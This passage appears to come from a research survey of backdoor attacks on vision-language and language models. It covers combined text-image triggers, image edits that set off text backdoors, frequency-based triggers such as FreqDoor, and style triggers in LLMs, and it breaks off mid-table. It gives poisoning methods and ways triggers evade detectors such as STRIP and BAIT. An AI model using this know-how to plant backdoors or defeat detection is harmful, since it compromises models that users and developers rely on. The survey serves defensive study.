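A combined trigger is meant to work only when both its text and image parts are present. This appeals to attackers because users are unlikely to produce both by accident, and a defender who checks only prompts or only images might miss the backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* describes combined triggers as often stealthier than single ones, but its own results weaken this claim.

The researchers trained models on combined triggers and then tested each part separately. For forced refusal, malicious injection and jailbreak, the text alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98.3% in every attack on both models. The image alone had an ASR of 0% for the first two goals, at most 3.6% for jailbreak and at most 11.2% for any goal. The image contributed somewhat more to concept substitution. With the simplified MABA attack on Qwen, for example, the ASR was 37.8% for the text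 alone and 50.1% for both parts.

This is largely because every poisoned example in the training data contained both the word and the patch, and every clean example contained neither. A model that relies only on the word therefore gets all of these examples right, and nothing in the loss pushes it to use the patch too. The model comes to rely on the word rather than the patch because the word is much easier to learn, as the tests of single triggers showed.

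An attacker can counter this with extra examples. For each poisoned example, the researchers added one copy with only the text part and another with only the image part, both with normal answers. The table gives the ASR for forced refusal, in per cent.

| Model and trigger | Extra examples | Text alone | Image alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, rare word and noise patch | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
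| LLaVA, rare word and noise patch | Yes | 79.1 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA, VL-Trojan | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA, VL-Trojan | Yes | 9.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen, rare word and noise patch | No | 99.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, rare word and noise patch | Yes | 9.8 | 0.0 | 93.6 |

With the extra examples, VL-Trojan's optimised patch came close to a true two-part trigger on LLaVA. The noise patch did so on Qwen but not on LLaVA, where the word alone still worked almost as often as both parts together. The attack can also become much weaker, as on LLaVA, where the ASR of the word and noise patch for jailbreak fell from 99.9% to 24.0%. The attacker also has to plant more data. The benchmark's 1% counts only examples with the full trigger, so adding two extra copies of each raises the share of altered examples to about 3%.

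A combined trigger without these extra examples is therefore less stealthy than it looks. Anyone who types the word sets off the backdoor, a defender can find it by searching text alone, and the attacker gains little or nothing by altering the image. The ASR measured with both parts present doesn't show this, so a claim that a trigger needs two parts should include the ASR for each part alone.

### Image editors and robots

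The imbalance also appears in models that produce pictures or movements instead of text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, studied InstructPix2Pix, which edits an image according to a written instruction. They paired image patches, such as a stop sign or a pair of glasses, with fixed words, and used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let v be a score that rises as the output gets closer to the attacker's target picture and further from the correct one. The credit for the text trigger is

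½ [v(text) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(image)]

This averages what the text trigger adds on its own and what it adds when the image trigger is already there. The interaction between the triggers is

v(both) − v(text) − v(image) + v(neither)

which is positive if the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Wang, Dai and colleagues tested 18 combinations of triggers, poisoning rates and training mixtures. The text's credit ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the image's from 0.004 to 0.14, and the interaction was negative every time.

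In one test with the glasses, the text had a credit of 0.891, the image had 0.106, and the interaction was −0.219. These values imply that the text alone raised the score by 1.00, the image alone by 0.22, and both together by 1.00, so the image trigger added nothing once the word was present.

Wang, Dai and colleagues found that models could learn these image triggers when trained on one kind of trigger at a time. The image triggers then had ASRs of 61% to 78%, against 99.6% for the words. Some of the mixed training sets also included examples with only the image trigger, which a model relying on the word alone would get wrong. Even so, with a white box as the image trigger and 5% of the data in each poisoned group, the same calculation gives the image alone an effect of only about 0.01. Learning the text trigger seems to have interfered with learning the image trigger.

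They suggest that the text may give training a stronger and more consistent signal, or that the model may discard fine image details that are hard to align with text. They didn't test either explanation directly.

*AttackVLA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three models that control robot arms using camera images and written instructions. The attacker poisoned 4% of the demonstrations to make the robot carry out a chosen sequence of movements. A fixed phrase succeeded in 66.7% of simulated trials on average, a fixed object in the scene in 46.2%, and the two together in 58.4%. Adding the object therefore made the attack less successful than using the phrase alone.

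The gap was smaller for the easier goal of making the arm stop moving. A single word succeeded 94.9% of the time, a red dot 88.3%, and the two together 93.5%. On one set of tasks, small visual triggers also worked very well, with a cup, a wine bottle and a popcorn container each succeeding at least 98.9% of the time. This is consistent with the idea that recognisable objects make better triggers than noise, but the poisoning rate was also higher, at 4% compared with 1% for the noise patch that failed.

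### Setting off a text backdoor with an image

Text and image triggers are less separate than these comparisons imply. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in VLMs using only text, then activated them by changing the image. Most VLMs process image and word embeddings as a single sequence, so if an image embedding matches that of the trigger word, the model may respond as if the word were in the prompt.

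Write E for the vision encoder, P for the projector, x for the image and t for the embedding of the trigger word. The attacker looks for a small change d such that, at some position i in the sequence,

P(E(x + d))ᵢ ≈ t

An attacker can make a model-optimised image trigger for a backdoor planted with a fixed word, but has to know the model's weights and the original trigger.

Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 13 VLMs from the LLaVA-1.6, InternVL-3, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 families. They trained each VLM on every combination of four kinds of text trigger and four target behaviours, which gave 208 backdoored models. Each training set had 200 clean prompts and a poisoned copy of each, so half of the data was poisoned. That rate is far higher than in the other VLM experiments, but they wanted working backdoors to study and weren't trying to plant them efficiently.

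For most of their results, they replaced some of the image embeddings inside the model with the trigger's embedding instead of altering the image. This tests whether the language model would respond if an attacker could make an image that produced those embeddings. The results varied widely. With a plain black image, a one-word trigger and 10% of the embeddings replaced, the rate of forced refusal rose from 5.0% to 100% for Gemma-3-4B and from 2.0% to 97.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only from 3.5% to 4.0% for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B.

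Changing real images was harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried it on eight backdoored models, with 100 photographs for each model and up to 500 optimisation steps per photograph. They succeeded on five models, for 100, 83, 48, 4 and 4 of the photographs. Their method calculates gradients only through the encoder and the projector. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, this cut the computation per step to about 1/22 of that needed to optimise through the whole model, and both approaches worked on all 100 photographs.

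The paper's headline figure, an increase in ASR of up to 330% on Gemma-3-4B, matches a test in which the original text trigger worked only 18.5% of the time and the replaced embeddings worked 80% of the time. Some backdoors were also imprecise. All four InternVL-3-14B models with a refusal backdoor refused to describe any ordinary photograph, even with no trigger in the text or the image. Wang, Yang and colleagues excluded 26 of the 208 models from their tests on photographs, including models that always showed the target behaviour.

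The attack had no effect on Llama-3.2-11B, which keeps image embeddings out of the text sequence and feeds them to the language model through separate cross-attention layers. The text trigger for forced refusal worked on this model every time in one configuration, but replacing up to 90% of the image embeddings never activated the backdoor. This suggests that the architecture matters, although the evidence comes from only one model. For VLMs that process image and text embeddings in one sequence, filtering trigger words out of prompts may not be enough to block a text backdoor.

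### Models covered so far

The direct comparison of fixed text and image triggers in VLMs used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only LLaVA was tested at a 5% poisoning rate. *Under the Skin* covers more models, but all its backdoors began as text. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) extends backdoor tests to the newer Qwen3-VL, along with LLaVA-1.6 and MiniGPT-v2. It reports high success rates with optimised image triggers, but doesn't show whether a fixed word still outperforms a fixed patch on Qwen3-VL.

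## Warping, hidden noise and frequency changes that depend on the image

Early defences against backdoors looked for a pattern that every triggered image had in common. For each label, Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to any clean image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, that patch is probably close to the attacker's trigger. STRIP examines one input at a time, laying other pictures over it and checking whether the model's answer changes, as it normally would. A patch that survives the mixing keeps producing the attacker's label.

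Both methods suit fixed triggers. Researchers working on image classifiers therefore designed triggers that alter each image differently, for instance by warping it or hiding noise in it. In September 2026, Prodhan and colleagues applied the idea to VLMs with FreqDoor, which changes the strengths of the waves that make up an image.

### Bending the whole image

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, triggered a classifier by bending the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on a sheet of rubber and stretched the sheet a little in places. Write M for the warping field, which lists how far to shift each point, and W for the operation that applies it. The triggered image is

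x' = W(x, M)

The attacker draws a smooth random warping field M once and uses it for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. Shifting the edge of a road sign alters the pixels along that edge, while an area of plain sky looks the same after the shift. No single mask and pattern could reproduce these changes across images, so the warp counts as a content-aware trigger.

The simplest version of the attack failed against Neural Cleanse, the main defence it needed to evade. A model trained only on clean and warped images had a high ASR, but it had learned small pixel-level side effects of warping instead of the warp. Neural Cleanse found a sparse pattern of dots that had the same effect on the model. Nguyen and Tran solved this by adding a third group of training images, which they warped with a randomly disturbed version of M and labelled correctly. The model then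 had to recognise one particular warp to classify all its training images correctly.

With that change, Neural Cleanse rated the backdoored models as normal on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.55% and clean accuracy was 94.15%. STRIP also failed, because it lays another picture over the warped image, which breaks up the warp. When Nguyen and Tran used a phone to photograph 50 triggered images on a screen, the model still gave 96% of them the attacker's label. They assumed an attacker with full control of training.

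They also tested whether people could see the warp. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 road-sign images and 25 warped copies into genuine and altered. The participants were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the trigger was a patch. They mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones.

This is much better than a patch, but the paper's title calls the warp "imperceptible", and participants were wrong less often than the roughly half the time expected if they couldn't see it at all. They recognised some of the warped images because the signs weren't quite round. The test was hard for the attacker because participants knew what to look for. A user who had never heard of the attack would presumably miss more.

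### A different noise pattern for each image

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argued that most defences at the time worked only because triggered images shared the same trigger. Their attack, which other papers call ISSBA or SSBA, hides a short string of text in each image.

The attacker trains two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and a string, such as the name of the target label, and hides the string in a nearly identical copy of the image. The decoder learns to recover the string. The encoder must adapt its changes to each image to keep them hard to see, so each image gets its own noise pattern. The attacker then uses the encoder to make triggered images, gives them the target label and adds them to a training set. A classifier trained on that set learns to associate traces of the hidden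 string with the label.

A neural network makes the noise, but the encoder doesn't use the classifier under attack, so this trigger is content-aware and not model-optimised. In tests, an encoder trained on photographs of faces worked almost as well on a classifier of everyday objects. The attack also needs only data poisoning, unlike Nguyen and Tran's generator-based input-aware attack.

On 200 classes from ImageNet, with 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% and clean accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.5%. Poisoning 2% was enough for an ASR above 95%. The noise also withstood the defences it was designed to evade. For a classifier backdoored with a white square, Neural Cleanse reconstructed something like the square, but for the hidden string it produced a meaningless pattern. Fine-Pruning removes neurons with low activity on clean images. After it had removed 20% of the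 neurons in one layer, the ASR of a faint overlay fell below 10%, while the ASR of the hidden string stayed above 95%.

Li and colleagues then tested whether each noise pattern worked only on its own image by adding the noise made for one test image to another. On ImageNet, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the match between noise and image mattered a great deal. On a dataset of faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are similar enough for the trigger to carry over.

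The result for faces weakens the claim that such triggers leave defenders nothing to reconstruct. If noise made for one face works on nearly all others, the attacker has in effect produced a reusable trigger, which a defender could look for. Using different noise in every image therefore does not guarantee that the model has learned something that depends on the image. Abbasi and colleagues report that, in general, tools for reconstructing triggers work on reusable patches but perform poorly on sample-specific triggers. The test on faces suggests that the boundary between the two depends on the dataset.

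### Amplitude and phase

FreqDoor changes pictures using the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes with a certain width and direction. Wide, low-frequency stripes account for gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while narrow, high-frequency stripes account for texture and sharp edges.

For one colour channel of an image x, with height H and width W, the transform calculates a coefficient for the wave that has u cycles down the image and v cycles across it:

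F(u, v) = Σₕ Σ_w x(h, w) e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W)) = A(u, v) e^(iP(u, v))

The amplitude A is the strength of the wave, meaning the contrast between its light and dark stripes. The phase P is its position, meaning where the light stripes fall. Adding all the waves with the right amplitudes and phases restores the original picture exactly.

Phase carries most of the information about what a picture shows. An outline appears where many waves line up, and their phases determine where that happens. Changing the amplitudes somewhat in a photograph of a dog, while keeping the phases, alters the contrast, lighting and texture but leaves the dog's shape and position the same. An attacker can therefore change amplitudes quite a lot before the picture's content becomes harder to recognise.

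Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, had already used this for backdoors in medical imaging. They wanted a trigger for models that label every pixel of a scan, for example to separate a tumour from the surrounding kidney. A patch covers some of the pixels the model has to label, while changing amplitudes leaves the outlines in place. On photographs of skin lesions, their trigger had an ASR of 99.5%.

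### How FreqDoor mixes two images

FreqDoor uses essentially the same trigger, although Prodhan and colleagues do not cite *FIBA*. What they add is the application to VLMs. The attacker chooses one source image and a band of frequencies. Within that band, the attacker mixes the amplitudes of the clean image with those of the source:

A' = (1 − a)A_clean + aA_source

The amplitudes outside the band stay the same. The attacker then rebuilds the image from the new amplitudes and the clean image's phases. The number a sets the trigger's strength and defaults to 0.15.

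Even with the same source and mixing weights, the change in the pixels depends on the host image. Suppose a wave has an amplitude of 100 in the clean image and 40 in the source. The new amplitude is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 91, so the wave weakens by 9. If the same wave has an amplitude of 20 in another clean image, the new amplitude is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 23, so the wave strengthens by 3. Even two images with the same amplitude would change in different places, because each keeps its own phases, which determine where the wave's stripes fall.

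Blending 15% of a source picture into a photograph mixes in both the amplitudes and the phases of the source's Fourier coefficients, so the source's outlines show faintly in the result. FreqDoor mixes in only the amplitudes and keeps the photograph's phases, so those outlines don't appear. The altered amplitudes should look more like a change in lighting or contrast than like a second picture.

Feng and colleagues noticed that mixing in amplitudes from some other image might also set off this kind of backdoor. To prevent this, they added training images mixed with 1,000 other sources and labelled them correctly, much as Nguyen and Tran had done with random warps. FreqDoor's training set has only clean images and images with the attacker's trigger, and Prodhan and colleagues report no test with other sources. Their backdoor may therefore respond to a wider range of changes than the attacker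 intended, perhaps including some ordinary photo filters.

### Results on three VLMs

The attack inserts the attacker's words into an otherwise normal caption or answer. Prodhan and colleagues trained on clean and poisoned examples in a ratio of 60 to 40, so 40% of the training examples carried the trigger. They also controlled the training. They updated only the projector and minimised

L = L_clean + L_poisoned + λL_meaning

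The first two terms are the usual next-word prediction losses, one on clean examples and one on poisoned examples. The third, weighted by λ, rewards the model for choosing words whose embeddings are close to those of the words in the intended answer. This is meant to keep the rest of a triggered answer faithful to the image.

They tested three open VLMs on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr8k and COCO, and on two sets of questions about images, VQAv2 and OK-VQA. The table gives the ASR in per cent. The last column gives the ASR for a plain patch, which they report only for BLIP-2.

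| Test | FreqDoor, BLIP-2 | FreqDoor, InstructBLIP | FreqDoor, LLaVA | Patch, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Captions, COCO | 89.3 | 83.6 | 54.5 | 99.2 |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 99.9 |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 99.8 |

On COCO, the attack failed on nearly half of the triggered images for LLaVA. Prodhan and colleagues attribute the lower scores on COCO to its greater variety of pictures and captions. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why LLaVA fell so much further than BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. LLaVA's connecting part is a light projection module, while the other two models use a Q-Former, a transformer that extracts information from the encoder's output. Since the attacker trains only the connecting part, a simpler one may be less able to pick out a faint signal, though no experiment tests this.

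The plain patch did at least as well as FreqDoor on every BLIP-2 test, and ten percentage points better on COCO, so any advantage of FreqDoor must lie in stealth. But on COCO, the model backdoored with the patch also produced the attacker's text for 32.8% of clean images, which would soon draw attention. The paper doesn't report this figure for FreqDoor, so it isn't clear whether FreqDoor avoids the problem.

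The trigger that does less harm to the rest of the output differs between tasks, so output quality doesn't settle the matter either. On VQAv2, FreqDoor's trigger lowered BLIP-2's score for correct answers only from 56.1 to 56.0, while the patch lowered it from 57.4 to 54.4. On COCO captions, FreqDoor's trigger did more harm. It lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, from 30.6 to 23.5, while the patch lowered it from 34.8 to 33.5.

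A poisoning rate of 40% is very high compared with the 1% and 5% in *BackdoorVLM*. This attacker can easily use such a high rate because they run the training and nobody else needs to see the data. The results therefore don't show whether someone who could only plant examples in another developer's data would succeed.

Results for related triggers suggest that they might. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the examples used to fine-tune OpenFlamingo, another open VLM. A trigger hidden in the low frequencies reached an ASR of 98.9% on COCO, and WaNet's warp reached 96.7%. The goal was easier, though, since an attack counted as successful whenever the word "banana" appeared in the output.

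### Trading visibility for success

Prodhan and colleagues measured how the trigger's strength affects its success and visibility by varying a at test time on models trained with the default trigger. The table gives the ASR in per cent and the PSNR of the triggered images. It also gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel as a share of the full brightness range, calculated from the PSNR as RMS = 10^(−PSNR/20).

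| Share from the source (a) | PSNR, dB | RMS change | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33.0 | 2.2% | 24.4 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.15 (default) | 27.8 | 4.1% | 89.6 | 84.4 | 46.8 |
| 0.25 | 24.1 | 6.2% | 99.2 | 94.0 | 55.2 |
| 0.35 | 21.4 | 8.5% | 99.2 | 92.0 | 54.0 |

For InstructBLIP, raising the ASR from 31.6% to 84.4% lowered PSNR by about 5 decibels, so the change to the pixels almost doubled. Increasing the value from 0.15 to 0.25 added another ten points to the ASR but made the images visibly worse, again as measured by PSNR. Values above 0.25 gave the attacker no further gain on any of the three models.

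These figures describe one set of models, trained only with a = 0.15, so they do not establish the best trade-off an attacker could reach. A model trained with a weaker trigger, such as a = 0.05, might respond to that trigger far more often than these models do.

The published formula also seems to leave something out. If all the mixing took place inside the band, tripling a from 0.05 to 0.15 would triple the RMS change, but the change rose only from 2.2% to 4.1%. The paper mentions a separate mixing ratio for frequencies outside the band, which was held constant in this test. A constant amount of mixing there would explain why the RMS change did not triple.

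A second test restricted the trigger to low, middle or high frequencies, again without retraining.

| Band | PSNR, dB | RMS change | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29.2 | 3.5% | 56.0 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Middle | 45.6 | 0.5% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| High | 47.7 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Low-frequency triggers activated the backdoor about half the time, while middle- and high-frequency triggers rarely did. Prodhan and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is mainly sensitive to low frequencies, but the test can't establish this because the three triggers differ greatly in strength. Photographs have most of their contrast in the low frequencies, so mixing 15% of the amplitudes there changes the pixels about seven times as much as doing so in the middle band. A high-frequency change of 0.4% is about one brightness level out of 255, and a model might also ignore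 a low-frequency change that small. Comparing the bands at the same PSNR would show whether frequency or strength explains the difference.

For BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the low band alone also did much worse than the full default trigger, so the other frequencies seem to help when the low ones are present.

### Is the trigger imperceptible?

Prodhan and colleagues describe the trigger as "visually imperceptible". At the default setting, the RMS change is 4.1% of the brightness range, or about 10 levels out of 255. Most people would see a uniform brightening of 10 levels if they compared the two versions side by side, but few would notice it in the altered version alone. FreqDoor's change is uneven, so some areas change by more than 10 levels and others by less.

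PSNR can't settle the question, because it averages over the whole image and doesn't reflect what the change looks like. In experiments by Li and colleagues, hidden noise had a PSNR of 27.2, close to FreqDoor's, and they judged that the images looked natural. An opaque white square in the corner scored 25.6. The same square at 10% strength scored 45.8, far better than the noise, yet they found it "still quite obvious" on dark backgrounds. By PSNR, FreqDoor at its default is only about 2 decibels better than the opaque square, though the two papers used different images.

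SSIM was 0.90 at the default setting, which isn't especially close to 1 either. A smooth change in lighting probably attracts less attention than you would expect from these numbers, and the preserved phases keep the objects intact. But Nguyen and Tran asked people to inspect the warped images, and Prodhan and colleagues ran no such test. We can therefore only guess that the change is hard to notice without the original, and the evidence doesn't justify calling it imperceptible.

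A defender can also inspect an image's frequency spectrum. According to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), the amplitude mixing in *FIBA* is hard to see in the image but visible in the frequency domain. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) had already found that many other triggers leave strong artefacts in the high frequencies, where natural images have little content. A trigger concentrated in the low frequencies would largely avoid a test for those artefacts, but FreqDoor shifts all triggered images towards the amplitudes of one source. A defender who compared enough of them with clean images might find that shared shift.

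### Compression, blur and detectors

A user's software often compresses or resizes an image before a model receives it, which could damage a faint trigger. Prodhan and colleagues tested JPEG compression and Gaussian blur but did not report the strength of either. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

| Model and dataset | No change | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 99.6 | 64.0 | 61.5 |
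| BLIP-2, COCO | 89.3 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| InstructBLIP, Flickr8k | 99.8 | 64.0 | 75.9 |
| InstructBLIP, COCO | 83.6 | 59.1 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 98.4 | 53.2 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 54.5 | 51.6 | 9.8 |

The abstract's claim that the attack "remains effective" under common preprocessing is fair for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, since more than half of the triggered images still activated the backdoor. For LLaVA, however, blur nearly eliminated the backdoor.

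This is surprising because blur mostly removes high frequencies, and LLaVA had responded only to low ones in the band test. Either the blur was strong enough to weaken low frequencies too, or the projector had learned a combination of features that blur disrupts in some other way. Blurring takes little compute, but it removes the backdoor from one model and leaves it largely working in another, so a defender can't rely on it without knowing the model.

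Prodhan and colleagues also tried the detectors STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Beatrix. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers along the main directions of variation in a model's internal features, and Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among those features. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

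| Detector | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.583 | 0.485 | 0.463 |
| Beatrix | 0.990 | 0.810 | 0.578 |
| STRIP | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.433 |

The results depend heavily on the model. Beatrix could nearly always tell triggered images from clean ones on BLIP-2 but did little better than guessing on LLaVA. The abstract cites only the results for Spectral Signatures on InstructBLIP and LLaVA, which are among the most favourable to the attack.

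At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, Beatrix detected 57.6% of triggered images on BLIP-2 and 21.6% on InstructBLIP. The BLIP-2 figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 57.6% detection rate at that threshold limits the AUROC to about 0.979, which is lower than the reported value. On LLaVA, STRIP was useless because it flagged 53.1% of clean images and 34.4% of triggered ones.

LLaVA's apparent resistance may partly reflect a weaker backdoor. STRIP detects answers that stay the same when they should change, so it has nothing to detect in a triggered image that never produced the attacker's text. On COCO, 45.5% of triggered images didn't produce that text, though the paper doesn't specify which dataset the detectors ran on.

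STRIP detected FreqDoor fairly well on the other two models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. This result is more telling because FreqDoor's pixel changes vary from image to image, and image-dependent triggers were expected to defeat STRIP, as the warp and the hidden noise both did in classifiers. STRIP may have worked here because a broad shift in amplitudes partly survives when another picture is laid on top, whereas a precise warp does not.

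Content-aware triggers may not have much of an advantage against defences designed for VLMs either. Fang and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo with a loss that penalises outputs for staying the same when part of the image changes. The ASR fell from 98.9% to 48.7% for a plain patch, from 98.5% to 58.6% for an overlay, from 96.7% to 45.8% for WaNet's warp, and from 98.1% to 27.1% for a generator that makes a separate pattern for each image. Both triggers that varied with the image ended with a lower ASR than the fixed ones, though WaNet's was only slightly below the patch's.

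### SIG, a fixed wave

Using waves doesn't by itself make a trigger depend on the image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced SIG, the sine wave that *BackdoorVLM* later tested on VLMs. For an image with m columns, SIG adds the following to the pixel in row i and column j:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here Δ is the amplitude of the wave and f is the number of cycles across the image. SIG adds a wave with the same amplitude and phase every time, while FreqDoor rescales many waves already in the image without shifting them.

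A defender can therefore find SIG easily by averaging many triggered images, which blurs the pictures together but leaves the stripes visible. The same average would reveal much less about FreqDoor, because its changes fall in different places in each image. The defender would have to average the amplitudes instead.

Barni and colleagues designed SIG to avoid false labels. They added the wave only to training images that already belonged to the target class, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. However, they had to alter about ten times the share of images that attacks with false labels need. In their test on road signs, they altered 20% of the images in the target class, with a wave they considered almost invisible.

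Barni and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 26% to 78% by strengthening the wave at test time, with one danger sign as the target. These figures are averages over the seven types of sign that were easiest to attack, so the overall rate was presumably lower.

The sine wave in *BackdoorVLM* had a strength of 40, twice that of the wave in those road-sign training images. Its RMS is about 28 brightness levels, or 11% of the range, which gives a PSNR of roughly 19 dB. By PSNR, it changed the image far more than FreqDoor does, and the attacker could also use false outputs. The attack still mostly failed at a poisoning rate of 1%, with an ASR of 0% for malicious injection on both LLaVA and Qwen.

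The benchmark's results at a 5% poisoning rate count against its explanation that VLMs are robust to frequency patterns. At that rate, the wave's ASR on LLaVA rose to 99.8% for malicious injection and 92.3% for perceptual hijack, where the small patch did far worse. FreqDoor also shows that VLMs can learn a frequency-based trigger. A shortage of poisoned examples better explains the failure at 1%. Prodhan and colleagues poisoned 40% of FreqDoor's training set and did not test lower rates, so FreqDoor could also fail at 1%.

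## Triggers carried by wording, style or a speaker's voice

FreqDoor and the warp still require the attacker to alter an image before the model receives it. A trigger can also be a property of ordinary content, such as sentence structure, writing style, a common word or the sound of someone's voice. An attacker can add the property by rewriting an input. For example, changing "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" gives the sentence a structure that activates the backdoor. The attacker can also choose a property that occurs naturally and wait for an input that has it. If the trigger is the word "red", anyone who searches for a red dress activates the backdoor.

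In either case, the input contains no foreign object for a filter to find. But the property also occurs in clean data. Training on clean examples that have it can weaken the backdoor, because the model learns to respond to them normally. After deployment, people can trigger the backdoor by accident. A nonsense word such as "cf" has neither problem, since it rarely appears unless the attacker inserts it.

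### Sentence structure and writing style

Qi, Li and colleagues introduced syntactic triggers in *Hidden Killer* (2021) by rewriting sentences into a structure that was rare in the training data. Qi, Chen and colleagues made the first style trigger in *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021) by rewriting text in styles such as that of the Bible. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) presented a similar attack.

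On text classifiers, these triggers worked nearly as well as inserted words. When 20% of a set of film reviews was poisoned, the syntactic trigger had an ASR of 98.2% on the language model BERT, compared with 100% for a rare word. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) likewise describes triggers based on syntax or style as less effective than single words. The style attack also needed an extra loss term that trained the classifier to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, so its attacker has to control training. Researchers still test new defences against the syntactic trigger, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

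The gap can be much larger in models that write long answers. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked only with text in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, so their results show what a language model can learn about style but not how a VLM would combine style with an image. They used a language model to rewrite prompts in six styles and fine-tuned four open models with 20% of the examples poisoned. The backdoored model was supposed to answer normally and add a sentence containing the attacker's link.

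The table gives their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B as percentages. The last column shows the share of ordinary customer-support tickets that activated the backdoor in the models trained with an extra loss. The attacker had not trained on any tickets.

| Trigger | ASR, standard loss | ASR, extra loss | False activations on tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 98.5 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 74.5 | 100.0 | 36.5 |
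| Bible style | 50.5 | 96.0 | 2.5 |
| Shakespeare style | 11.0 | 94.0 | 3.5 |
| Poetry | 10.5 | 73.5 | 5.5 |
| Informal style | 8.0 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Legal style | 2.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 |
| Step-by-step structure | 1.5 | 94.0 | 2.5 |

Wei and colleagues blame the low ASRs on the length of the answers. The standard loss counts every token equally, so a short added sentence has little influence on training. Their extra loss singles out the L tokens of that sentence, t₁ to t_L. On poisoned examples it adds

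−(1/L) Σₗ log P(tₗ | prompt, answer, earlier target tokens)

and on clean examples it uses log(1 − P) in place of log P, which penalises the model for adding the sentence where it shouldn't. The explanation is incomplete, because the rare word reached 98.5% with the standard loss and the same added sentence. LLaMA must also have found the styles harder to learn than the word. The difficulty varies by model, since the six styles reached between 58.0% and 92.0% on Mistral without the extra loss.

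The backdoor triggered by legal style activated on nearly three-quarters of ordinary support tickets, perhaps because many tickets are formal. But the backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence, a remark about a 3D film, also activated on 36.5% of them, and support tickets are unlikely to contain that sentence. The extra loss therefore probably caused some of the false activations by making the model too likely to add the link. On the original task, it had raised the fixed sentence's false activations from 1.5% to 19.5%.

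A baseline that used ChatGPT's ordinary rewriting as the trigger style shows accidental activation more clearly. On three of the four models, it misfired on 73.5% to 97.5% of tickets, while Bible style never exceeded 2.5%. An attacker who wants few accidental activations would therefore do better with a distinctive style, but people notice such a style more easily, as in the paper's Bible-style prompt that uses "betwixt" in a question about databases.

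Automatic filters did worse than a human reader probably would. ONION, which flags words whose removal makes a text more predictable, caught about 80% of prompts with the rare word and none of those in Bible style. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output, did better, identifying the added sentence in 82.5% to 97.5% of backdoored models, depending on the style. Wei and colleagues reduced that to between 20% and 35% by putting a harmless stock sentence at the start of every training answer as a decoy.

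### Ordinary words in image search

*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* tests its attack, the Text-Guided Backdoor (TGB), mainly on CLIP in two tasks. In composed image retrieval, a user supplies a picture and describes a change, such as "the same dress in red", and the model searches for a matching image. If the description contains the trigger word, the backdoored model returns a picture of Hello Kitty. The other task is answering questions about medical images, where the trigger makes the model answer "not-seen".

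The trigger words were "flower" for CIRR (everyday photographs), "red" for FashionIQ (clothing pictures) and "gray" for SLAKE (the medical set). A retrieval attack succeeds if the target picture appears among the top results. The table gives the ASR in per cent for different ways of poisoning the data. The second column gives the share of trigger-word training examples that had the attacker's target.

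| Poisoning method | Share with attacker's target | CIRR, top 10 | FashionIQ, top 50 | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
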